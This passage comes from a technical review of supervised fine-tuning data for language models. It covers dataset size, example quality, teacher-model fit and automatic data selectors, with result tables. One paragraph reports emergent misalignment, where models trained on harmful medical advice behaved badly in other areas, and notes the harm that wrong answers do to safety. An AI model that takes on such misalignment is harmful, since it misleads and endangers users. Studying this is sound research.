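| 1/16 | 5,378 | 5.61 / 6.17 | 6,883 | 35.9% / 54.6% | 1,251 | 12.2% / 22.0% |
| 1/4 | 21,515 | 5.85 / 6.66 | 27,535 | 43.4% / 56.1% | 5,005 | 11.6% / 25.6% |
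| All | 86,060 | 5.88 / 6.63 | 110,142 | 49.1% / 57.9% | 20,022 | 18.4% / 26.8% |

With 1,344 examples, the 33-billion-parameter model already had 90% of its final chat score, and quadrupling the data from 21,515 examples barely changed it. This agrees with LIMA. The smaller model's accuracy in mathematics, by contrast, more than doubled between 1,720 examples and the full set. Code performance improved steadily in the larger model and unevenly in the smaller one, although the smaller model's dip at 5,005 examples was only one problem out of 164.

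Dong and colleagues conclude that performance in mathematics improves consistently with more data, but the larger model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 points between 6,883 examples and 110,142. One likely reason is that the full set contains only about 7,500 different questions, with many solutions to each, so most of the later examples repeated problems the model had already seen. The early plateau in chat is also uncertain, because a model judge scored the responses out of ten, and such scores may miss improvements that a test with right answers would detect.

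The researchers also mixed the three datasets. With 1/256 of each, the mixture mostly beat training on one source alone, raising the 33-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 29.2% to 36.5%. With all the data, the mixture did worse than training on one source on all three tests. Coding performance dropped most, with the HumanEval score falling from 26.8% to 18.9%, possibly because ShareGPT contains code in a different style. Mixing did less harm when the researchers removed the code and mathematics from ShareGPT.

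Training on the subjects one after another had a different drawback, because the model lost much of its mathematical ability as it learned to chat. Adding 1/256 of the maths and code data, about 500 examples, to the final chat stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 32.6% to 41.9% without lowering its chat score. The model therefore needed far fewer examples to keep most of its mathematical ability than to learn it.

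The point at which extra data stops helping varies even more for narrower tasks. *SFT-TA* (2025) trained models for thematic analysis, the sorting of qualitative research material into themes, on 100 to 900 examples and found little improvement beyond about 300. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fill gaps in computer code with fewer invented details. On some tests 5,000 examples were far too few, and the gains levelled off only between 20,000 and 50,000. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), Hossain and Karmaker fine-tuned models to extract the statements on which two accounts of an event agree or conflict, and got much of the improvement from a fraction of their roughly 17,000 training pairs.

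### Filtered and unfiltered additions

More examples help only if they are good enough. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with training data built from web passages written by people. A model wrote the request that each passage would answer, and the passage served as the response.

Researchers at Meta began with 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a volunteer project. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these to predict a request from its response, then used it to generate requests for 502,133 web passages. Many of the resulting pairs were poor, so a second model, fine-tuned on the same examples to predict responses from requests, rated every pair on a five-point scale. After a second round of rating with an improved model, 195,043 pairs scored at least 4, and 41,821 scored at least 4.5.

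Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of unfiltered and filtered data and compared their answers with those of text-davinci-003. Adding unfiltered pairs did not improve the win rate. Adding filtered pairs improved it steadily, and neither the 7-billion nor the 65-billion-parameter model had levelled off at 40,000 pairs. Model judges' preference for longer answers does not explain the difference, since responses in the most strictly filtered set were slightly shorter on average (1,663 characters) than those in the unfiltered set (1,722). Filtering helped even though the rating models let through a fair number of mediocre pairs.

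To compare datasets, the researchers fitted the win rate w to the number of examples N:

`w = α log N + C`

A higher α means that the same proportional increase in data raises the win rate more. The filtered web data, combined with the human-written examples, had an α of 6.95. Alpaca had 1.99, but a version with responses from GPT-4 had 5.40, so better responses alone nearly tripled the gain from the same proportional increase in data. FLAN v2, the collection of older research tasks, had 0.22, so adding more of it barely raised the win rate. LIMA's 2.86 is less informative because the set has only 1,000 examples from which to estimate the slope.

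The improvement in win rate does not show that the model gained knowledge. Fine-tuning raised the 65-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 54.8% to 59.0%, but the base model scored 63.4% without fine-tuning when its prompt included five solved questions. On this exam, at least, fine-tuning seems to have made existing knowledge easier to use.

Filtering may also matter less once there is plenty of data. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) points to evidence that the advantage of selected examples over random ones shrinks, and can reverse, as datasets grow.

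### How much data open recipes use

Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish their training data, so the best evidence on current practice comes from open recipes.

| Recipe | Date | Fine-tuning examples | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | November 2024 | 939,344 | 2 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | December 2025 | 2,268,468 | 2 |
| Olmo Hybrid Think, 7B | April 2026 | 2,932,239 | 2 |
| Olmo Hybrid Instruct, 7B | April 2026 | 2,153,716 | 2 |
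| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | 9,014,929 | 3 |

The Allen Institute for AI produced the first four. Its "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and its "Instruct" models answer directly. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that the training set for the Instruct version of Olmo 3 has 2,152,112 examples. The study discarded about a tenth of them for missing or invalid messages and used the rest.

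*Tulu 3* (2024) tested the effect of dataset size by training on smaller samples that kept the proportions of the full mix. Average performance kept rising up to the full 939,344 examples. GSM8K scores improved a great deal, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the data grew. The developers stopped at this size to save other prompts for the next stage of training.

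The developers also removed parts of the mix one at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's training. Without the maths datasets, which hold about 334,000 examples, GSM8K fell from 76.2% to 64.1%, but the average over all tests fell by only 1.9 points. Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores hardly moved. When they removed all the examples they had generated by asking a model to write from the viewpoint of an invented person, IFEval fell from 72.8% to 53.6%. About 30,000 of those examples, 3% of the mix, contained checkable instructions of the types that IFEval uses and probably account for most of that drop. Repeated runs of the full mix with different random seeds varied by only 0.3 points on average, so random variation does not explain these effects.

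The *Tulu 3* results also show that the power law for mathematics can greatly overstate the gains from more examples. According to the earlier curve, Llama-3-8B would solve every GSM8K problem with fewer maths examples than Tulu 3 contains. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, built on the slightly newer Llama 3.1, scored 76.2%. The comparison is loose because its data and test prompts were different, but returns must have diminished faster than the curve implies. A larger base model helped more, as it had in the experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 91.1% with the same data mix.

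*Olmo 3* (2025) used smaller experiments to choose its training data. Its developers trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples and then added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. Every added source raised the average score, from 39.2 to between 40.9 and 47.3, mainly by improving the skills it covered. Adding instructions with checkable constraints raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 and left the score on a mathematics test unchanged, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. The developers included at least part of every source in the final mix because nearly all of them improved results on some tests.

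Olmo 3's final example count overstates the variety of its data. The largest part, 752,997 maths examples, has 16 responses to each problem, so it covers only about 47,000 problems. The developers also reached a limit. When they fine-tuned the Think model further after the supervised stage, using reasoning written by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, the Think model's performance got worse. They took this as a sign that it was "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The change of teacher may also have contributed, because most of the earlier reasoning came from other models. The Qwen3 responses did help when the developers paired them with worse ones and trained the model to prefer them.

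The growth looks even larger when measured in tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 47.6 billion tokens for its Think stage and 3.4 billion for its Instruct stage, a fourteenfold difference between sets with fairly similar numbers of examples. Rufus-Air's responses contain about 27 billion tokens, roughly 40,000 times as many as LIMA's. The maths and coding-agent examples make up 19% of Rufus-Air's examples but 49% of its response tokens.

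Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, argue that supervised fine-tuning is "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up" for reinforcement learning. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and used 17 public datasets. After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.2% for the finished assistant that the base model's developers released. After seven stages of reinforcement learning, it scored 88.3%, so its strength in competition mathematics was already present after fine-tuning. On GPQA, however, the fine-tuned model was 5.7 points behind the developers' assistant. These results don't show how many of the nine million fine-tuning examples were necessary, because the two assistants differ in much more than the amount of data.

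### Where the findings conflict

LIMA and the mathematics experiments mostly measure different things. A thousand examples or fewer can be enough for an answer's style to satisfy a judge, while accuracy on hard problems is still rising. Both results also fit a single curve. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) models the loss as falling steeply with the first examples, then more and more slowly towards a floor. On such a curve, a small dataset provides most of the benefit and a larger one adds a little more.

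Studies also differ in the kind of data they add. Zhou and colleagues added more forum answers to a set of forum answers. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 added data for mathematics, code, safety and following precise instructions, and each addition mainly helped its own skill. Adding thirty dialogues to LIMA's training data similarly made the model much better at conversation, but some skills, such as mathematics, benefit from far more examples.

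Studies sometimes disagree even when their measurements are similar. Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues both filtered their data, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and used a model as the judge. Zhou and colleagues found that performance stayed flat up to 32,000 examples, while Li and colleagues found that it kept rising up to about 40,000. Li's web pages may have supplied more variety than Zhou's forum answers. Comparing two answers side by side, as Li did, may also reveal improvements that Zhou's grades from 1 to 6 miss. Nobody has run both datasets through both tests, so the cause is uncertain.

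The *Tulu 3* result, in which the full mix did best, is also hard to reconcile with that of Jha and colleagues, whose larger model did as well on benchmarks with 1,000 random examples as with all 56,200. The results most likely differ because the models had to learn different things. A model can quickly learn a short question-and-answer format, whereas the Tulu 3 average includes mathematics, programming and following precise instructions.

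Training time also complicates these comparisons, because Raghavendra and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, trained longer on larger datasets. When Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates constant, repeating a small set of reasoning examples worked better than adding new ones. That may not apply to other data. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained on 10,000 and 15,000 examples of specific tasks had the lowest loss on unseen examples after two epochs, and longer training brought no worthwhile benefit.

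Developers use so much data even where the curve is nearly flat because a small gain can be cheap. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on two passes through its 939,344 examples took six hours on 32 graphics processors, and most of the examples came from existing collections or from other models. A team that has to pay experts to write each response has good reason to stop much earlier on the same curve.

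## What makes a fine-tuning example good?

A team that can afford only a thousand responses has to decide which ones to pay for. Comparing whole datasets such as LIMA and Alpaca helps little, because they differ in length, authorship and requests. To isolate the effect of one property, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else the same, including the requests, which few experiments fully manage.

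### Correct responses

Wrong answers in fine-tuning data can badly damage a model that already works well. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on data with increasing shares of incorrect answers. When only 10% of the answers were incorrect, the model did dramatically worse than the original in both technical performance and safety. GPT-4o was already a finished assistant with near-perfect scores on these tests, so fine-tuning could lower its scores far more than it could raise them.

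Training on bad answers in one subject can also make a model behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) started from training data that contained harmful medical advice. Correcting selected harmful answers reduced the misalignment more than deleting them, and the same was true with a second base model and with financial advice. Deletion leaves fewer examples, which could explain the difference, but the researchers found some evidence that the corrected content itself mattered. Their comparison with paraphrased answers was inconclusive after three training runs.

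In other experiments, errors did little lasting harm. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compared training on all of a teacher's responses with training after removing the wrong ones or replacing them with correct ones, and found minimal differences. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images on 100,000 examples, 60% of them with corrupted responses. The model scored 39.1. Disabling the parameters tied only to the corrupted data, fewer than 1.4% of the total, raised its score to 57.1, compared with 59.3 for a model trained on 40,000 clean examples. The corrupted examples had apparently masked what the model learned from the clean ones without erasing it.

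A test's limit on answer length can also distort comparisons between fine-tuned and base models. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) varied the number of tokens that models could use in their answers. Fine-tuned models answered briefly and scored the same at every limit, while base models scored much higher once they had enough tokens to finish their reasoning. Fine-tuning therefore appeared to help under a tight limit and to hurt under a generous one.

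### Length and uniform style

The 1,000 longest Alpaca examples were mediocre by the usual standards, yet they produced a model that judges preferred to LIMA's. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of them 3.5 out of 5. AlpaGasus, a subset of Alpaca selected by the same scores, includes only examples that scored at least 4.5. Judges still preferred the model trained on the long examples to one trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples.

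Longer answers alone do not explain this preference. The LIMA model wrote answers of similar length and still lost. When Zhao and colleagues forced the models trained on AlpaGasus and the full Alpaca set to write at least 150 tokens, the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. People told to ignore length chose it over the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 judgments. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of training-response length, because long responses usually belong to requests that need them, so selecting by length also changed the requests.

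The researchers also kept the 1,000 requests and had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite each response, sometimes adding detail or bullet points. The trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, even though its answers became slightly shorter. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose too. The base model averaged 53.1%. Fine-tuning on the original long examples raised the average by about one point, while fine-tuning on LIMA raised it to 55.9% and on the rewritten examples to 56.4%.

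In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) used rewriting to study uniform style. They took 944 coding questions from Stack Exchange and 407 requests from LIMA, each with a human response. A chat model produced two alternatives to each response, one restating it in the model's own words and the other answering the request without seeing it. The researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on the coding sets and Llama-3-8B on the general ones, and had GPT-4 grade samples of the training responses for correctness.

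| Training responses | Coding: correctness grade | Coding: problems solved | General: correctness grade | General: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.70 | 26.6% | 4.14 | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5, restated | 3.70 | 29.8% | 4.00 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 3.45 | 31.0% | 4.16 | 5.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, restated | 2.68 | 26.6% | 3.89 | 3.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, direct | 1.70 | 26.4% | 3.48 | 6.2% |

Restating the human responses with GPT-3.5 left their content and correctness about the same, but fine-tuning on the restated versions raised the model's success rate on coding problems by more than three percentage points. A program checked the solutions, so a judge's preferences cannot explain the gain. Li, Hua and colleagues attribute it to consistency, since a single model uses similar sentence structures and layouts while human writers vary. But restating also replaced human prose with a language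 model's, which may be easier for the fine-tuned model to predict. Separating the two explanations would have required training on model-written responses in deliberately varied styles.

They also conclude that consistency cannot make up for very poor quality, citing the direct coding answers from Llama-2-13B. Their figures make this less clear. Llama's answers had less than half the correctness grade of the human ones, yet the model trained on Llama's answers solved almost as many problems as the model trained on the human answers.

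### Varied and difficult requests

The clearest evidence that diversity matters comes from an artificial task. *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) gave small models a string of letters and a replacement rule to apply to the first match. For example, the rule "aa becomes bac" turns caaba into cbacba. Every model trained on a million examples, but the number of rules varied, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than about 300 rules failed on new rules, however many examples of each rule they had seen. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded, even with few examples of each.

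The kind of variety also mattered. Models trained only on rules with one narrow pattern, such as repeated letters, did not learn to apply less restricted rules, but training on a mix of patterns helped. When fine-tuned on 50,000 algebra examples, the pretrained model Mistral-7B applied unseen rules better if the examples covered more distinct rules. For a model meant for a narrow set of rules, accuracy peaked when the training data included some rules from outside that set and fell when it included too many.

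*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) also found that, in symbolic tasks with a fixed data budget, adding instructions helped more than adding examples of each one. The threshold of 300 to 1,000 rules probably does not carry over to real assistants, because the small models had no pretraining on ordinary text, whereas a base model has already processed a huge variety of requests.

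The effect of difficulty is harder to separate from that of other properties. *A Preliminary Study of the Intrinsic Relationship between Complexity and Alignment* (2023) made existing requests more complex by representing each as a tree and adding 3, 6 or 10 nodes. The trained models' average win rate rose with each step, from 59.5% to 66.4% to 72.7%. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because more demanding requests probably also draw longer, more detailed responses.

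Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, found the opposite with a different measure. They tested how much placing one example in the prompt helped a model with similar requests, and more difficult examples tended to help less. The two findings can both be true, since an example can be difficult because it sets a demanding task or because its response is confusing or badly matched to the request.

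### Why a stronger teacher can be worse

Developers often use the strongest model they can afford to write training responses. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this practice with 20 teacher models and five student models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. In the main experiment, every teacher answered the same 100,000 requests, and the researchers averaged each student's results on two tests scored by a model judge. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost all the students, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B. But Qwen2.5-72B, also a large model, was one of the two best teachers overall.

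In a separate comparison, GPT-4 was the least effective of seven teachers for a 4-billion-parameter student. The student scored 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's responses, compared with 16.2 on Qwen2.5-72B's and 14.9 on Gemma-2-9B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges disliked the shorter answers the student learned from GPT-4. The result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4's responses contained less to learn. The researchers suggest that the other reversals occurred because a large model's responses can be too far from what a small student already knows.

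Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) tested fit more directly in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. Their method, GRAPE, gathers several responses to each request, calculates the probability p(y | x) that the untrained student assigns to each response y given request x, and keeps the most probable response. Their first experiment used about 80,800 requests in mathematics, coding and logic, with responses from several strong models. They filtered the responses by their answers, so the candidates differed mainly in how they reached a valid answer. The table gives each student's average score on coding and mathematics tests.

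| Student | Responses from Llama-3.1-405B only | Three times as many random responses | Best-fitting responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Training on the best-fitting responses gave the best results in every comparison, including those with the strongest teacher's responses and with three times as much data. In a second experiment, responses were selected from existing answers to 350,400 requests in the training data of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama-3.1-8B scored an average of 30.8 when trained on the least probable responses, 32.8 on random ones and 35.9 on the most probable. The paper labels the least probable set "Highest", apparently referring to its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The order was the same for Mistral and Qwen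 students. Because the requests and the number of examples stayed fixed, this is strong evidence that the choice of response caused the difference.

Choosing responses that fit the student model could help because fine-tuning changes a model most on the parts of a response to which it assigns low probability. If the probability is low because of unfamiliar phrasing or a skipped step, much of that change teaches the student to imitate the teacher's habits, and may disturb abilities the student gained in pretraining. GRAPE may also favour short responses, because the probability of a whole response falls with every extra token.

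Responses can fit the student model too closely, since it learns almost nothing from a response it would have written anyway. When Zhang, Dai and Peng trained base models on solutions from a fine-tuned copy of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell to 29.4, compared with 36.8 for the original training set. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the solutions. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the base model Gemma-2-2B learned best from its own instruction-tuned version. This is probably because Google's instruction-tuned version had received much more training than the fine-tuned copies, so its responses were familiar to the base model but still better than its own.

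### One request, three responses

An invented example shows how the standards can conflict. The request is: "A shop raises a price of 50 euros by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. What is the final price, and what single percentage change has the same effect?" The right answer is 48 euros, a cut of 4%. A developer has three candidate responses:

- Response A reads, in full, "50 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 48 euros, equivalent to −4%."
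- Response B has a friendly opening, a heading and bullet points. It explains at length that equal percentages cancel out, so the price is still 50 euros.
- Response C reads, "20% of 50 is 10, so the price goes up to 60. 20% of 60 is 12, so it goes down to 48 euros." It leaves out the second question.

The losses below are also invented, but plausible for a small student model that has seen many worked solutions. A lower loss means a more probable response.

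| Response | Rank by correctness | Rank by judge appeal | Average loss per token | Tokens | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 20 | 28 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 120 | 108 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 35 | 17.5 |

The best response depends on the standard. A is the only complete and correct response, a judge that does not check the arithmetic may prefer B, and C fits the student best. The ranking by fit also depends on how fit is calculated. B fits better than A per token, but A is more probable as a whole because it is short.

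The GRAPE results support checking correctness first and then choosing by fit. Checking only the final price would remove B, and choosing by fit would then select C, which would teach the student to skip half of the question. Checking both parts would leave only A. The developer would do better to generate more candidates until one has C's simple steps and also states the 4% cut.

### Misleading examples and irrelevant text

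In some experiments, making the data worse in an obvious way did little harm or even helped. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter model on 756 language tasks. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, a worked example and a new input to answer. In one version, the worked examples had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training inputs per task, the model trained on this version did almost as well on new tasks as one trained with correct examples. With 200, the model trained with correct examples did slightly better.

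The wrong answers were only in the prompt's worked examples, and the response the model had to learn was still correct. The experiment therefore shows that the model barely used those examples during training. It does not show that wrong training responses are harmless. Misleading examples did lower the model's scores at test time.

Much of the model's improvement came from learning which answers were allowed. One training input per task raised the share of classification answers in a valid format from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from about 13% to 43%, close to the 42.6% expected from choosing at random among the valid labels. With 200 inputs per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model learned more than the format. Alpaca, trained on a wider range of requests, made more use of task definitions. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions, its score on tasks that require written text fell from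 44.4 to 34.8.

In *Input-Time Scaling*, Huang and Guo (2025) compared LIMO, a carefully curated set of fewer than 1,000 maths problems with written reasoning, with 1,000 random maths examples from OpenThoughts, a much larger collection with unchecked answers. They also added a description of an invented person to each problem, sometimes one unrelated to mathematics. The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with ranges covering the different kinds of description.

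| Where the descriptions appeared | LIMO | OpenThoughts sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50.5% | 56.8% |
| Training only | 48.0–53.5% | 33.3–38.3% |
| Test only | 38.3–51.7% | 56.7–60.0% |
| Training and test | 43.3–58.3% | 61.7–73.3% |

The unchecked examples did better than the curated ones even without added text, and much better with it in both the training and test prompts. Adding the irrelevant text only in training lowered the OpenThoughts model's score by about 20 points, so the text did not improve the data by itself. Matching the training and test prompts seems to have mattered more than what the descriptions contained. Huang and Guo suggest that the extra text stops the model from relying on shortcuts in the problem's wording, but they did not test this explanation directly.

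The size of the gains is uncertain because the two exams have 60 questions in total, the researchers ran the 32-billion-parameter models once per setting, and the best result is the highest of 16 combinations. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did as well or better with LIMO. Curation is also not the only difference between the datasets, since QwQ-32B, from the same family as the student, generated the OpenThoughts reasoning. A better fit with the student could therefore explain part of that dataset's advantage.

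Enlarging the OpenThoughts sample to 15,000 examples made the results about 15% worse. If training on the larger set also used 240 updates of 48 examples, the model went through the small set more than eleven times but never finished one pass through the large one. The experiment would then compare repeating a few examples with seeing more examples once, and would not show that extra examples are harmful.

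### Causes and correlations

Many claims about quality come from training models on different datasets and checking which properties accompany good results. In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 129 models, each on 1,000 examples, using different mixtures of four sources. Loss on unseen requests tended to be lower when the examples scored higher for naturalness, coherence and likely human preference, but also when they scored lower for understandability. Clear writing is unlikely to make data worse, so the last result probably reflects overlap between the scores or differences between the sources.

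Fit also has correlational support. Harada and colleagues found that datasets with low perplexity under the base model tended to bring larger gains, while average length was only a modest predictor. In the study by Xu and colleagues, however, a separate model's ratings of teachers' responses predicted the ranking of teachers with a correlation of 0.87, and adjusting the ratings for fit raised this only to 0.89. A measure of difficulty reached 0.84, although Han and Huang found the opposite relationship with their measure.

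The controlled experiments are a better guide. Fit has the strongest causal evidence on real data, at least among responses that are good enough to learn from. The evidence for diversity is equally direct but comes mostly from artificial tasks. Correctness also has a causal effect, though the harm from errors ranges from negligible to severe depending on the student model and the kind of error. Rewriting experiments show that the way a response is written matters, but they don't separate the effect of uniform style from the effects of detail or fit. The evidence for difficulty is weaker because longer responses may explain the benefit, and length has so far only been shown to correlate with good results.

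## Can good examples be selected automatically?

Nobody can read a million examples, so researchers have built selectors, programs that score every example in a data pool and keep the best. A natural test is to compare a selector's picks with a random baseline, a training set of the same size drawn at random from the same pool. Selectors tend to beat this baseline in the papers that introduce them, but several well-known ones failed to when other researchers tried them on larger pools. The selector that did best on the larger pools had sample questions from the tasks it was selecting for.

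### How selectors score an example

AlpaGasus uses GPT-3.5 to score each example from 1 to 5 and keeps the highest-scoring examples as the training set. The scores do not depend on which model will be trained on the data.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much the request helps a model predict the response:

`IFD = mean loss of the response given the request / mean loss of the response alone`

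The loss is the quantity that training minimises, averaged over the tokens of the response. A value near 0 means that the request makes the response almost fully predictable, so the model has little left to learn from the example. A value near 1 means that the request barely helps the model predict the response. The selector keeps the examples with the highest values below 1, because at 1 or above the request does not help at all. Before scoring, the original method trains the model briefly on about 1,000 varied examples to give it some experience of following instructions.

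Two invented examples show the calculation. In the first, the request is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response is "Canberra.", which the model splits into two tokens, the name and the full stop. With the request, the model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so the mean loss is 0.16. Without the request, the text could begin with almost anything, so the probabilities fall to 0.0001 and 0.1 and the mean loss rises to 5.76. In the second example, the request is "Give me one piece of advice" and the response is "Never stop learning". Its three tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 with the request, and 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 without it.

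| Response | Mean loss given the request | Mean loss alone | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.16 | 5.76 | 0.03 |
| "Never stop learning" | 1.84 | 2.70 | 0.68 |

The advice has the higher Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score because many other answers would have served equally well, but that doesn't make the request difficult.

Researchers also disagree about the formula. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) divide perplexities instead of losses, as do Han and Huang. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, so this ratio depends on the difference between the two losses. The two toy examples then score 0.004 and 0.42, in the same order. But a third response with mean losses of 0.1 and 0.3 would rank below the advice when dividing losses (0.33) and above it when dividing perplexities (0.82). The score can also be sensitive to wording. When Fu and colleagues replaced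 "average" with "mean" in a request about four numbers, its IFD dropped sharply.

DEITA selects examples for both quality and diversity. Its developers had ChatGPT rate examples for quality and complexity, then trained other models to predict those ratings. The selector ranks the pool by the predicted ratings and works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one already in the set.

LESS estimates what training on an example would do to the model. The user supplies some examples of the target task. The method trains the model briefly on part of the pool and saves several versions along the way. For each version, it calculates the gradient of every example, which is the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters. The score of a pool example d for a target task v is

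`score(d, v) = sum over saved versions i of η_i × cos(g_i(d), g_i(v))`

Here g_i is the compressed gradient for version i, and η_i is the learning rate at that point. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. If they point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on d should also lower the loss on v.

RDS+, the method that Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, developed, also starts from examples of the target task, called queries, but compares hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. RDS+ takes the hidden states from the last layer and averages them over the text, with token i of L having the weight

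`w_i = i / (1 + 2 + ... + L)`

In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because each token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that token. The method then measures the cosine similarity between every query and every example in the pool. It cycles through the queries, adding the most similar remaining example for each, until the set is full.

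### Tests against random choice

Diddee and Ippolito compared random selection with AlpaGasus, IFD, DEITA and a rule that picks the examples with the longest responses. They trained LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, selecting 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from one of four pools that ranged from 15,000 to 196,000 examples. No method beat random selection consistently. On Dolly, a pool of 15,000 examples written by people, IFD was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer could not have relied on a trial with 5,000 examples to choose a method for 10,000.

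The ranking also changed from test to test. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, DEITA beat random selection in every configuration, although its lead was smaller at the largest training size. On MMLU, random selection came last by a clear margin, but it was competitive on an average that included other standard tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the whole pool beat training on every subset, selected or random.

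The selectors were still finding useful examples. Diddee and Ippolito also removed every example that any selector had chosen and drew random sets from the rest. Models trained on these sets did worse than the others in most comparisons. An ordinary random sample probably contains enough of the useful examples to make a selector's advantage small.

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) selected from two larger pools, OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT from WildChat. They tested six selectors that need no outside grader, drawing 10,000 examples with each, and compared them with five random draws of the same size. The table gives average scores across tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

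| Pool and base model | Five random draws | IFD | LESS | Best of six selectors | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0–59.3 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | 51.6–54.0 | 48.7 | 50.8 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5–59.6 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama-3-8B | 52.8–54.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

In three of the four rows, the best selector scored higher than every random draw, but by at most one point. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the best of six results will look good partly by luck, and a different selector came first on each pool. IFD scored below the worst random draw in three rows.

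These results are weaker evidence against the selectors than they appear. Xia and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for any method, but they seem to have compared only a handful of scores from tests with very different averages, which would hide a modest improvement. LESS is also designed to use examples from the tasks being tested, but they gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target, so it had no information about those tasks.

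A much simpler rule did better with the weaker base model, Llama-3-8B. The researchers sorted each pool into clusters of similar examples and took the longest from each. Llama-3-8B then averaged 56.2 when trained on the examples chosen from OpenHermes and 55.5 on those from WildChat, higher than with any random draw or any selector. The rule did not help Qwen2-7B.

### Choosing from millions

Ivison and colleagues built the largest of these experiments from the source datasets of Tulu 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. Tulu 2 was trained on only a small part of some sources, chiefly FLAN and Open Orca, a collection of FLAN tasks with responses from GPT models. The researchers restored the missing examples to make a pool of 5.8 million, then sampled 200,000 of these as a second pool. They selected 10,000 examples from each pool for each of seven tests and fine-tuned a separate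 copy of Llama-2-7B on each set. The table shows the average over the seven tests.

| Method | Chosen from 200,000 | Chosen from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Similarity by a small text-comparison model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity by a large text-comparison model (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run |
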